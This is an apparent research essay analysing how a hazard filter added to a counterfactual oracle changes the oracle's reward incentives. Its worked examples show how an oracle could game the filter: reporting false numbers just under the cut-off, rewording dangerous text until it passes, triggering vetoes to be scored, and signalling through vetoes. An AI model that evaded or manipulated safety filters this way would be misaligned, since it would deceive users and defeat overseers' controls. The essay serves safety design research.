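# Hazard filters on a counterfactual oracle: when withholding an answer changes the reward

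## Counterfactual oracles, erasure and hazard filters

An oracle, in AI safety research, is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only in rare, randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer. In those episodes, an automatic scorer compares the answer with what happened. In all other episodes, people read the answer and the oracle earns no reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presented the design as a way to get useful forecasts from a system that earns no reward by manipulating its users. A hazard filter is a separate, cruder device that inspects each answer before release and withholds those whose content looks dangerous. A designer may well want both, but the two can interfere with each other because each keeps some answers away from readers.

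### Why rewarding accuracy can reward manipulation

An oracle is appealing because it can do so little. But people use its answers to make decisions, so it can still affect the world through them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke model the worst case. They assume that the box around the oracle is perfect, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible outputs, labelled e, would eventually lead its users to let it out, perhaps through persuasion, bribery, blackmail or an unnoticed side effect. Escape brings the maximum possible reward, so a reward-maximising oracle outputs e whatever the question. Nobody knows how easily an answer could manipulate a person, and a design that can handle an oracle this dangerous should also handle a milder one.

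An oracle can cause trouble without escaping. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within the week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. If the system is rewarded for being right, and its answer affects what happens, it has an incentive to influence the outcome as well as predict it.

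Often more than one answer would come true if the oracle gave it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would be correct once announced. Both earn the same squared-error score on average, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which one the oracle gives, and the company's fate depends on how the tie is broken. When the candidate answers don't tie, the score favours the more predictable future. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, find this case more worrying because life is chaotic, and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile AI.

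### Proper scoring rules and the assumption behind them

The usual tool for getting honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule. Let F be the quantity in question, o the number that the forecaster reports, and 𝔼 the expected value. A scoring rule S(F, o) is proper, in Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition, if its expected value is highest when o = 𝔼(F), so that the forecaster does best by reporting its actual expectation. They give a recipe for building one from any strictly convex differentiable function g:

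S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)·g′(o)

A forecaster whose expectation of F is m expects a score of g(o) + (m − o)·g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score never exceeds g(m) and reaches it only when o = m. With g(o) = o², the rule becomes the familiar −(F − o)² plus a term F² that the forecaster cannot change.

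The argument needs that last clause because it treats m as a fixed number, and m is not fixed if the forecast affects the outcome. The classical literature mostly took for granted that forecasters cannot influence the events they predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. They prove that without it, classical proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts. In some cases no correct forecast exists. For example, a prediction of rising Covid-19 cases may prompt social distancing that prevents the rise.

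### The erasure design

Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle's answers influence the world, but they reward the oracle only when its answer has no influence. An episode runs as follows.

1. A user asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle outputs an answer o.
2. A random draw determines whether the erasure event E occurs. The probability of erasure, ε, is small.
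3. If E does not occur, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do people read o.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, follows F through a source that the designers chose in advance, and pays the oracle the score S(f, o) once the final value f is in.

Writing I_E for an indicator that equals 1 when E occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward is

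R = I_E · S(F, o)

The expected reward from giving the answer o is then a product:

𝔼(R | o) = P(E | o) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E, o)

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument concerns the expected score on the right. Since nobody reads an erased answer, the answer cannot affect F in an erased episode, and so

𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every o.

The design depends on this condition. It makes m fixed again within the erased episodes, as the tangent-line argument requires, so the oracle does best by reporting o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody ever saw the report.

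The probability P(E | o) matters just as much, although their paper passes over it. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the chance of erasure as 𝔼(I_E), with no o in it, which amounts to assuming that the draw does not depend on the answer. Given that assumption, P(E | o) = ε whatever the oracle says, and ε only rescales the reward. For the squared-error rule, with m now standing for 𝔼(F | E), the whole expression becomes

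𝔼(R | o) = −ε · [(o − m)² + Var(F | E)]

and only the squared distance between o and m responds to the oracle's choice. If the chance of erasure varied with o, the oracle would be maximising a product of two things that both move, and the best answer would no longer have to be m.

By the same reasoning, the oracle has no incentive to give the escape output e. The output can only work if someone reads it, and the reward is zero in every episode where someone does. In an erased episode, e is just a poor forecast. This assumes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scorer, a condition that Armstrong and O'Rourke state themselves.

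*Understanding Agent Incentives* describes the same arrangement using a biased coin that selects either a read mode, where the reward is always zero, or a reward mode, where nobody reads the answer. The system never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world, because the state of the world doesn't affect the reward in read mode and the answer doesn't affect the world in reward mode. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) instead draws the oracle as two linked worlds, an actual one and a counterfactual one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the counterfactual world.

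A counterfactual oracle is useful only for some questions. An automatic scorer must be able to grade the answer without human help, and the event in question must still play out when the answer is hidden. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is informative only if somebody tests the treatment in the erased episodes. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because its answer could influence F. The number of questions is less of a problem, because one erasure event can cover many of them, with their scores added together.

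### What the oracle learned in the experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a toy problem. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people do read it, investors and consumers react, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. So if a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8 when people read the prediction.

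The network learned only from erased episodes, where its mean squared error fell to zero, but its error stayed above zero in the episodes where the public saw the prediction. A fully trained network predicts the profit a company would make if nobody read the prediction, and the actual profit is 1.3 times as large when the public reads it. Based on the published numbers, the mean squared error in the public episodes should therefore settle at about 19 if users ask about all 26 companies equally often. For the company above, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in the public episodes would have had an incentive to predict 10.5, the only forecast that would have come true once published.

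This network is too small to plan manipulation, and the task contains no escape output. So the experiment illustrates which quantity the oracle learns to report, while the claim about manipulation still depends on the algebra.

The standard complaint about the design is also about the gap between the two error curves. Heitzig argues that the premise "nobody reads this" is false for anyone who has just read the answer, so when the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the oracle has described the wrong world. The founder would learn her chances in a world where neither she nor her investors had consulted an oracle, which may still be worth knowing but is not quite what she asked. The complaint does not apply to questions whose outcomes are unaffected by the forecast, such as next week's rainfall.

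### Erasure as the selection of training data

Wei Dai points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that erasing an answer is the same as selecting the current episode for training. On this reading, a counterfactual oracle is a supervised learner, which improves by comparing its outputs with correct labels. Its output cannot affect the process that produces the labels, it keeps learning for as long as it is in use, and its training episodes are chosen at random.

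Paul Christiano had earlier described that last ingredient under another name, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally gather training data before they deploy a system, which may then meet cases unlike those it learned from. Christiano proposes instead to label a random subset of live cases for training, chosen only after the learner has committed itself on each case. If the learner cannot predict the selection, it cannot distinguish the training cases from the rest, so good behaviour on the training cases has to carry over to the others. A learner that could predict the selection could behave well only on the training cases. Christiano doubts that anyone will need a cryptographic random number generator for this, but considering that extreme version is useful as a check that a nearly watertight solution exists.

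The guarantee is only statistical, so rare faults surface slowly. For example, if one answer in 10,000 is badly wrong and the erasure rate is one in 100, the scorer will evaluate a bad answer about once in a million episodes. Also, only the behaviour that the score measures carries over, which here is accuracy.

A deeper worry is what kind of system the training produces. Wei Dai thinks it misleading to call the design safe without qualification, partly because a trained model may not pursue its training objective. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner adds that a physical machine computes the loss, that the oracle's output might affect this machine, and that making the machine harder to hack still leaves developers running a system that looks for ways to hack it. Wei Dai came to agree with much of this. In Wei Dai's view, the ideal model would minimise its error while acting as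 though it had no causal influence on the label, even if it did have some, but that seems a rather unnatural result for training to produce.

Hudson and Treutlein call roughly this property consequence-blindness. An oracle is consequence-blind if it does not take the consequences of its prediction into account when choosing the prediction, and consequence-aware if it does. An oracle that answers questions about a counterfactual world can still be consequence-aware. They compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, who may pick an answer to impress their friends even though the question is about a fictional world. They think a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind. They also think an oracle that is blind to all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of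 no training process that makes it more likely.

Consequence-blindness is easy to confuse with being episodic, which is a weaker property. Armstrong's *Contest*, a 2019 call for good questions to put to an oracle, describes an episodic oracle as one that runs for a single episode, collects its reward by the end of it, and is motivated only to do well in that episode. Such an oracle has no long-term schemes, but it may still be sensitive to any effect its answer has on its score before the episode ends. With a hazard filter in place, that includes any effect of setting off the filter.

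### Why add a hazard filter

The discussion so far has been about removing a motive, but an answer can be dangerous without one. Suppose someone asks for the text of a chemistry paper due to appear next year, and the paper will contain a recipe for a nerve agent. A perfectly honest oracle may print that recipe.

In the replies to *Contest*, one entrant proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, over some future period, so that the field could have its own future work early. Another commenter asked what would happen if some other AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate people. The oracle would then reproduce the manipulation, though it had no aim of manipulating anyone itself. A third participant argued more generally that if a hostile AI arises in the world where the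 oracle stays silent, any long message the oracle predicts from that world's future could be the hostile AI's work. Erasure does not prevent this, because the oracle is doing what its reward encourages, and a more accurate oracle would copy the hostile AI's message more faithfully.

The obvious remedy is to screen the output, and at least one current proposal does this for a predictor that has no stake in outcomes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose training never rewards a prediction for its effects after deployment. Because releasing its predictions directly could lead to misuse, a guardrail first estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system outputs a "no prediction" symbol instead of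 the answer. The guardrail is sensitive to consequences, but Bengio and colleagues see no contradiction, because it belongs to the code around the predictor and applies a criterion that people have set and can audit.

The separation is easy to keep in their design because the predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so releasing or withholding an answer doesn't affect the current training run. A counterfactual oracle lacks this protection because it learns while in use, from a sample of the same answers that the filter is sorting. The mechanism that supplies this sample is itself meant to stop people from reading answers.

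### Two ways for an answer to go unread

A veto, V, is the filter's decision to withhold an answer. It differs from an erasure, though the two look much the same to a user, who asks a question and gets no answer. Someone might treat them as one kind of event because scored episodes are scarce and a vetoed answer, being unread, seems to meet the requirement that nobody saw it.

Erasure is decided by a draw that is independent of the answer, so P(E | o) = ε for every answer o. A veto depends on the answer's content, so P(V | o) is high for some answers and low for others. This is necessary because a filter that withheld all answers with equal probability couldn't screen out hazardous ones. The oracle can't influence the draw, but it can do much to change the probability of a veto by rewording an answer, adding or dropping a detail, or shifting a number.

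Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper does not include a filter, and no published work appears to analyse a counterfactual oracle combined with one, so the consequences have to be derived from the reward formula. A designer might score a vetoed answer, leave it unscored, penalise it, or apply the filter only after the reward is settled. If the veto affects whether an answer is scored, the constant ε in the expected reward is replaced by a probability that depends on o. The oracle can then raise its reward by means other than accuracy, and the argument that it will report 𝔼(F | E) no longer holds.

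## Working out whether the oracle gains by triggering or evading the filter

The oracle's incentive depends on the order of four events: the erasure draw, the filter's inspection, the scoring and the reading. Once that order is specified, a designer can use the reward formula to calculate the expected reward of an answer that passes the filter and of one that is withheld. The oracle can gain by triggering the filter if withholding an answer raises its expected reward, and by evading the filter if withholding lowers it. Because the oracle can pick any answer, honest or not, its behaviour depends on whether the answer with the highest expected reward is one that the filter would pass or one that it would stop.

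The calculation assumes that the oracle maximises its expected reward for the current episode and knows how the filter and the reward work. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* assumes the same of the agents it analyses, either because their designers built them for the framework or because they learned about it in earlier training. The calculation also assumes that the erasure draw is independent of the answer, and that people behave exactly the same after a veto as after an erasure, so their reactions to a veto don't affect the result yet. An unscored episode gives zero reward. A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* asks why the learner shouldn't simply skip such episodes, but that is a question about training algorithms, to be considered after the rewards are worked out.

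Let s(o) be the score the oracle expects for an answer o that nobody reads, and let V equal 1 if the filter withholds the answer and 0 otherwise.

### Four ways to connect the filter to the reward

A reading-path filter leaves the original design unchanged, so the reward is still I_E · S. The draw comes first. If there is an erasure, the answer goes to the scorer, which ignores the filter. If there is no erasure, the oracle's reward is fixed at zero before the filter inspects the answer and decides whether people may read it.

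An unscored veto occurs when engineers place the filter directly on the oracle's output channel. The filter checks every answer first, and a withheld answer reaches neither the readers nor the scorer, so the reward becomes I_E · (1 − V) · S.

A scored veto sends every unread answer to the scorer, so a veto counts as an erasure and the reward is max(I_E, V) · S. This is tempting because scored episodes are scarce. It also fits a literal reading of *Contest*, which describes a counterfactual oracle as one whose objective matters only in worlds where people don't see its answer, since people don't see a vetoed answer either.

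A penalised veto keeps the original scoring but subtracts a fixed amount λ from the oracle's reward each time the filter withholds an answer, to try to discourage hazardous answers. The reward is I_E · S − λV.

Averaging over the draw gives the expected rewards:

| Arrangement | Reward | Expected reward if the answer passes | Expected reward if the filter withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-path filter | I_E · S | ε · s(o) | ε · s(o) |
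| Unscored veto | I_E · (1 − V) · S | ε · s(o) | 0 |
| Scored veto | max(I_E, V) · S | ε · s(o) | s(o) |
| Penalised veto | I_E · S − λV | ε · s(o) | ε · s(o) − λ |

The reading-path filter is the only one under which an answer's reward never depends on whether it triggers the filter. V drops out of the reward formula, so the oracle faces the same problem as without a filter and still does best by reporting its expectation.

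A causal diagram leads to the same conclusion before anyone chooses a scoring rule. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) proves that an agent can benefit from control over a variable only if a chain of causal arrows leads from that variable to the reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that if a chain runs from the agent's decision through a variable to the reward, at least one model with that diagram gives the agent an incentive to control the variable.

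These results are easiest to apply to erased and unerased episodes separately. With a reading-path filter, no path leads from the veto to the reward in either kind of episode. In an erased episode nobody would have read the answer anyway, and in an unerased episode the reward is always zero. An unscored veto adds an arrow from the veto to the reward in erased episodes. Scored and penalised vetoes add one in unerased episodes, where the original design kept the reward constant. A diagram can show only that an incentive is possible, because the incentive's direction and size depend on the numbers.

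### A worked example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a laboratory will run a risky procedure next month and a user asks the oracle for the percentage yield, F. The filter withholds any number above 48, because a high yield would tell a reader that the procedure is worth copying. The erasure rate is ε = 0.01. The oracle's belief about F has mean m and variance 4, and the score is

S = c − (F − o)²

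where c is a constant chosen by the designers. The expected score of an unread answer is then

s(o) = c − 4 − (o − m)²

The laboratory runs the procedure no matter who reads the forecast, so the forecast cannot affect the yield. The example therefore satisfies the classical assumption that forecasts do not affect outcomes. Boeken and colleagues study what happens when that assumption fails. In this example, any distortion must come from the oracle's influence over its own scoring.

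**Unscored veto.** With c = 0, every score is zero or negative, and an honest answer that passes has an expected reward of 0.01 × (−4) = −0.04. An answer above 48 triggers the filter and earns zero. The oracle therefore triggers the filter on every question, even if it expects a yield of 10 and has nothing hazardous to report, so readers get no forecasts.

With c = 10, the honest expected score is 6, so the oracle loses by having an answer withheld. Suppose it expects a yield of 50. The filter would stop the honest report, which would earn nothing. A report of 48 passes with an expected score of 6 − 2² = 2, or 0.02 after multiplying by the erasure rate, so the oracle reports 48. Lowering its answer in this way increases its expected reward as long as the error is less than √6, or about 2.4. For higher expected yields, every passing answer has a negative expected reward, and the oracle does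 better to give an answer that the filter will stop. Any withheld answer earns zero, whether it is 55 or 99.

**Scored veto.** With c = 10, a veto raises the expected reward of an honest forecast from 0.06 to 6, because it makes scoring certain. An oracle that expects a yield of 46 can get part of that gain by overstating its forecast. If it reports to one decimal place, it can trigger the veto by answering 48.1, which is 2.1 above the yield it expects. Its expected reward is then 6 − 2.1² = 1.59 instead of 0.06. Overstating raises the expected reward whenever the expected yield is above about 45.6.

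The oracle can trigger the filter without distorting its forecast if its answer includes text that the filter reads and the scorer ignores. An honest forecast of 46 followed by an alarming sentence earns the full 6. The oracle can also use unscored text to evade the filter. If vetoes reduce its reward and the filter stops an explanation because of its wording, the oracle can rephrase the explanation until it passes, without changing the forecast or removing the dangerous content.

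With c = 0, the scored veto has the opposite effect. An oracle that expects 50 and says so has an expected reward of −4, because its answer is certain to be scored and the score will probably be negative. Answering 48 instead lowers the expected score slightly, to −8, but the answer is then scored only one time in a hundred, so the expected reward is −0.08. The oracle will shift its answer by almost 20 to avoid the veto, since 0.01 × (4 + 19.9²) is about 4.

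**Penalised veto.** Suppose λ = 1. The oracle receives the penalty in every episode in which the filter stops its answer, but an inaccurate answer reduces its reward only in erased episodes. Moving the answer d units from the truth lowers its expected reward by 0.01 × d², so the oracle gains by moving the answer to avoid a guaranteed penalty of 1 if d is less than 10. An oracle that expects a yield of 57 will therefore report 48. The constant c makes no difference, because the oracle receives it in erased episodes whether or not the filter stops the answer.

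The effects in the example are as follows.

| Arrangement | Setting | Expected yields affected | The oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-path filter | any c | none | its expectation |
| Unscored veto | c = 0 | all | any number above 48 |
| Unscored veto | c = 10 | 48 to 50.4 | 48 |
| Scored veto | c = 10 | 45.6 to 48 | just above 48 |
| Scored veto | c = 0 | 48 to 67.9 | 48 |
| Penalised veto | λ = 1, any c | 48 to 58 | 48 |

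Triggering the filter mostly makes the oracle less useful, because people miss forecasts they could safely have read. Evading it is worse, because it gives readers a false number that they have reason to trust, or hazardous text in a form the filter doesn't recognise. In this example, evasion also partly defeats the filter's purpose, because a reader who understands the incentive will take a report of exactly 48 as a hint that the expected yield may be higher, which the filter was meant to hide.

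The penalty falls on answers that the filter detects, so it doesn't necessarily make the oracle avoid hazardous answers, as a supporter of penalties might want. The oracle can escape the penalty with the least loss of score by making the smallest change that gets past the filter, which in the example is to give a false yield. Applying the penalty only in erased episodes would help, because the penalty and the score would then carry the same weight. With λ = 1, the oracle would accept an error of at most 1 to escape the penalty, but it would still be rewarded for evasion.

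Lowering the erasure rate ε can raise the largest worthwhile error. Designers have a reason to keep ε low, since users get no answer when an erasure occurs. Under a penalised veto, the largest worthwhile error is √(λ/ε), so cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 10 to almost 32. Under a scored veto with c = 0, the same cut raises it from about 20 to about 63. Under an unscored veto, the limit doesn't change, because ε multiplies both the gain from being scored and the loss from being inaccurate.

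Bundling questions under one erasure event, as Armstrong and O'Rourke allow, also enlarges the distortion. Suppose the oracle answers ten such questions in one output, and the filter withholds the whole output if any number in it is above 48. With an unscored veto and c = 10, the ten honest scores have an expected total of 60. If only one honest answer would trip the filter, the oracle gains by misreporting it by up to √60, or about 7.7, rather than the 2.4 for a single question, because a veto would now lose it all ten scores.

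### How the score's zero point sets the direction

The difference between c = 0 and c = 10 would have been harmless in the original design. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a proper scoring rule stays proper if one adds a function of the outcome alone. A designer can therefore move the score's zero point, perhaps to keep most rewards positive, and a forecaster will still do best by being honest. When a filter affects scoring, however, moving the zero point can turn an oracle that triggers the filter into one that evades it.

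Under an unscored veto, the oracle loses by having its answer withheld when its expected score is positive and gains when that score is negative. Under a scored veto, it gains when the expected score is positive and loses when it is negative, because a veto makes it more likely to receive the score. An honest oracle's expected score is c minus the variance of its belief, so c can also be read as a limit on uncertainty. With c = 10 and an unscored veto, the oracle would rather answer when that variance is below 10 and have its answer withheld when it is above 10.

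Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper contains two rules that give the oracle different incentives here, −(F − o)² and 2oF − o². The second is what their recipe gives for g(o) = o². The rules differ only by F², and in their design they are interchangeable because that term enters the reward in every erased episode, whatever the oracle answers. With an unscored veto, the oracle still cannot change F², but it can decide whether the term enters its reward.

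Under the squared-error rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of −Var(F), which is never positive, so an unscored veto gives the oracle a reason to trigger the filter. Under 2oF − o², an honest forecaster expects 𝔼(F)², which is never negative, so the same veto gives the oracle a reason to evade the filter. For example, an oracle that expects a yield of 90 would earn nothing for saying so, because the filter would veto that answer. By answering 48, it expects a score of 2 × 48 × 90 − 48² = 6,336, or a reward of about 63. It would rather answer 48 than accept the veto for any expected yield above 48, however high.

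Scoring vetoed answers reverses both incentives. Under 2oF − o², an oracle that expects a yield of 25 would earn an expected 6.25 for an honest answer, which would pass the filter. An answer just above 48 would be vetoed, so the oracle would be certain to receive its score. That answer would be wrong by 23, but its expected score would still be close to 25² − 23² = 96. The oracle therefore gains by nearly doubling its forecast to trigger the filter.

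The choice of zero point can also matter. If an oracle expects a yield of 50 and the laboratory asks how far the yield will exceed 50, instead of asking for the yield itself, the oracle's honest answer changes from 50 to 0. Its expected score under 2oF − o² falls from 2,500 to 0, so it no longer has a reason to evade an unscored veto for that forecast, even though both questions give the user the same information.

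The same thing happens with probability forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) define the quadratic score of a forecast p, when outcome i occurs, as 2pᵢ minus the sum of the squared probabilities. They describe it as equivalent to the Brier score, a standard measure of squared error for probabilities. For an honest forecaster, the expected quadratic score is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is positive. The Brier score, turned into a reward, is the quadratic score minus 1, which is never positive. Their other main example, the logarithmic score log pᵢ, is also at most zero. It is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models. Under an unscored veto, an oracle rewarded with the logarithmic score would do better by triggering the filter whenever it was less than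 certain.

Answers in words raise a related problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to ask a counterfactual oracle for the most likely value x of some variable and its probability o. If the oracle reports o honestly, its expected score is g(o). They choose an increasing g so that the oracle gets the highest expected score by naming the most likely value. This works because the oracle can choose what it is scored on.

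Suppose that the candidates are three chemical compounds with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that g(o) = o², and that an unscored veto stops any answer naming the likeliest one. Naming the likeliest compound earns nothing, while naming the second passes the filter and has an expected score of 0.09. The reader then receives an accurate probability for the wrong compound, so checking the oracle's calibration would not reveal the problem. If g(o) were o² − 0.5 instead, naming either compound that passes the filter would have a negative expected score, and the oracle would do best by letting the filter stop its answer.

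### Filters without a sharp threshold

A real filter is unlikely to have a cut-off as sharp as 48. It may treat similar answers differently, or the oracle may not know where the cut-off is. In either case, the oracle faces a veto probability v(o) that rises gradually with the answer.

Let π(o) be the probability that the scorer grades an answer. Under an unscored veto π(o) = ε · (1 − v(o)), and under a scored veto π(o) = ε + (1 − ε) · v(o). In both cases the oracle maximises π(o) · s(o). For the squared-error score, setting the derivative to zero gives

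o − m = π′(o) · s(o) / (2π(o))

The left side is the distortion in the forecast. On the right, π′(o)/π(o) is the relative rate at which the chance of being scored changes with the answer. The sign of s(o) determines whether the oracle moves towards or away from answers that are more likely to be scored.

Suppose that at the answer the oracle chooses, the veto probability is 1% and rises by one percentage point per unit of forecast yield, with c = 10 and the other numbers as before. Under an unscored veto, the oracle understates its forecast by only about 0.03, because one more percentage point of veto probability reduces its chance of being scored by about 1%. Under a scored veto, it overstates by about 1.2, because scoring is otherwise so rare that the extra point raises the chance of it by about half. Under a penalised veto, o − m = −λv′(o)/(2ε), so the oracle understates by 0.5 when λ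 = 1.

Softening the filter replaces a few large distortions near a threshold with smaller ones wherever the veto probability changes with the forecast. The smaller distortions may be harder to notice because the forecasts no longer bunch at one number.

At the honest answer, o = m, the derivative of the expected reward is π′(m) · s(m). Honesty can be optimal only if the filter is flat at that point or the honest expected score is zero. Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about forecasts that influence the events they predict. In their setting, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They prove that under fairly mild smoothness conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest, because honesty would require an exact coincidence between the scoring rule and the forecast's influence. In their simulations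 with the quadratic score, errors above 5% to 10% were common. Those error sizes don't carry over to a filtered oracle, but honesty fails to be optimal for the same reason in both cases, which is that a proper scoring rule favors honesty reliably only when the forecast has no effect besides receiving a score.

### Why no fixed payment for a veto is neutral

Changing the reward for a vetoed answer from zero to another constant, k, would make the oracle indifferent to the veto only if the honest expected score equaled k whatever the oracle believed. Suppose the designers give a reward of k in every erased episode in which the filter has withheld the answer, and the ordinary score in every other erased episode. An honest answer that passes then has an expected reward of ε times the honest expected score, while a vetoed answer has an expected reward of εk.

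No constant k can equal the oracle's honest expected score for every belief it might hold. Let G(P) be the expected score of a forecaster who holds belief P and reports it honestly. Gneiting and Raftery show that, under a technical condition on infinite scores, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it derives in a particular way from a strictly convex function, and that this function is G. Strict convexity means that if P and Q are different beliefs, a forecaster whose belief mixes them with equal weight expects a lower score than the average of G(P) and G(Q). If k equals both G(P) and G(Q), it is therefore higher than the honest expected score for the mixed belief.

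One can also see this without the theorem. A forecaster who doesn't know whether P or Q is correct has to give one report for both cases. That report cannot be the best one for both, so the forecaster expects to do worse than someone who first learns which is correct.

With the squared-error score and c = 10 again, suppose one oracle expects a yield of 46 and another expects 50, each with a variance of 4. Both have an honest expected score of 6, so setting k = 6 makes a veto neutral for them. A third oracle considers those two beliefs equally likely. Its mean is 48, but its variance is 8 because it is unsure which mean is correct. Its honest expected score is only 2, so it gains by triggering the filter and receiving 6. If the designers lower k to 2 to remove that incentive, the first two oracles lose when their answers are withheld. An oracle that expects 49, again with a variance of 4,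 then gains by reporting 48 to evade the filter, because its expected score is 5 instead of 2.

The squared-error rule scores only the mean of a forecast, so it doesn't penalise a forecaster for getting the rest of the distribution wrong. For such a rule, convexity is strict only between beliefs with different means. This is enough for the proof, because the designers need a payment that works for oracles with different forecasts. In the special case where every question has a variance of exactly 4, k = c − 4 would be neutral for all of them. But the variance measures the oracle's own uncertainty, which differs from question to question and shrinks as the oracle learns, and the designers usually don't know it.

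Gneiting and Raftery warn about a practical version of this problem in weather forecasting. Average scores from different places or seasons are hard to compare because some weather is easier to predict, so a forecaster may score better in one season without having more skill. If a veto earns a fixed reward, the oracle faces a similar comparison on every question, between that constant and a score that depends partly on how predictable the outcome is. It therefore has an incentive to trigger the filter on hard questions and evade it on easy ones, regardless of how hazardous the answer is.

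The same argument applies to the other arrangements. A scored veto is neutral only if the honest expected score is zero for every belief, which is the same impossible condition with k = 0. A penalised veto is neutral only if λ = 0, which turns it back into a reading-path filter. Rewarding a vetoed answer at the same rate and in the same episodes as any other answer would be neutral, but that reward varies with the score, so it isn't fixed.

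### Abstention in language models

A language model faces a similar choice when it either answers a question or abstains. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because of how benchmarks grade "I don't know". Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. They prove that abstaining is then never the best response, because a guess might be right and a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining.

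An oracle under an unscored veto faces the same rewards if its scorer gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a veto taking the place of "I don't know". Suppose the oracle is 99% sure of an answer that the filter will stop, and another answer has a 0.5% chance of being right and will pass. The first earns nothing and the second has a small positive expected reward, so the oracle gives the reader an answer it considers almost certainly false.

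Kalai and colleagues propose to grade against a stated confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of one half, a mistake costs 1 point, and with a threshold of 0.9 it costs 9. By choosing the penalty, the examiner decides how sure a model should be before it answers.

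The counterfactual oracle that Everitt and colleagues describe uses the first of these schemes. In an erased episode, when nobody reads the answer, it earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If a veto is unscored, the oracle gains by triggering the filter when its best answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If the designers instead give a reward of k for a veto in an erased episode, the oracle gains by triggering the filter whenever its confidence in its best answer is below (1 + k)/2. The reward therefore sets a confidence threshold, even if the designers meant it only as compensation for a withheld answer.

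When the oracle answers "I don't know", it admits uncertainty, and the user can act on that. When the filter vetoes an answer, the user takes it to mean that the answer was dangerous. If the oracle triggers the filter because it is unsure of next month's yield, the user will wrongly believe that the question had a dangerous answer and won't learn how confident the oracle was.

The resemblance is closer where a grader must recognise abstentions from the wording of a reply. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on stated scoring rules in open language models, uses a simple rule of this kind as one of its grading methods. The rule counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains an expression such as "not sure" or "unknown", or if a reasoning model runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. Like a hazard filter, the rule sorts replies by features of the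 text, and a reply can have those features for reasons unrelated to what the rule is meant to detect.

Kalai and colleagues can solve their problem by changing the payoffs because they want the decision about whether to answer to depend on confidence. A hazard filter should stop dangerous answers however confident the oracle is. Any fixed payment makes a veto more attractive to an unsure oracle than to a confident one, so a designer cannot achieve this by adjusting k.

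## Deciding what users see when an answer is withheld

The payoffs worked out so far rest on the assumption that people behave the same way after a veto as after an erasure, which is hard to arrange. A user who asks for a forecast and gets nothing will wonder why, and if she decides the answer was dangerous, she may sell her shares or cancel an experiment. People can't see what the oracle wrote, but they can see that the filter withheld it, and the oracle has some control over whether that happens.

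### What people learn from a veto

If a filter only passes or stops answers, an onlooker sees one of two outcomes. An oracle that can write either kind of answer can choose which outcome the onlooker sees, and so can send one bit. If the filter also attaches one of k reason codes to each veto, such as "chemical hazard" or "market-sensitive", there are k + 1 outcomes, and the oracle can send up to log₂(k + 1) bits without anyone reading its answer. With seven codes, that is three bits. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could choose between deploying an answer, abstaining and deferring, which would carry about 1.6 bits if users could distinguish all three. These figures are upper limits, since the oracle may not be able to trigger every outcome at will.

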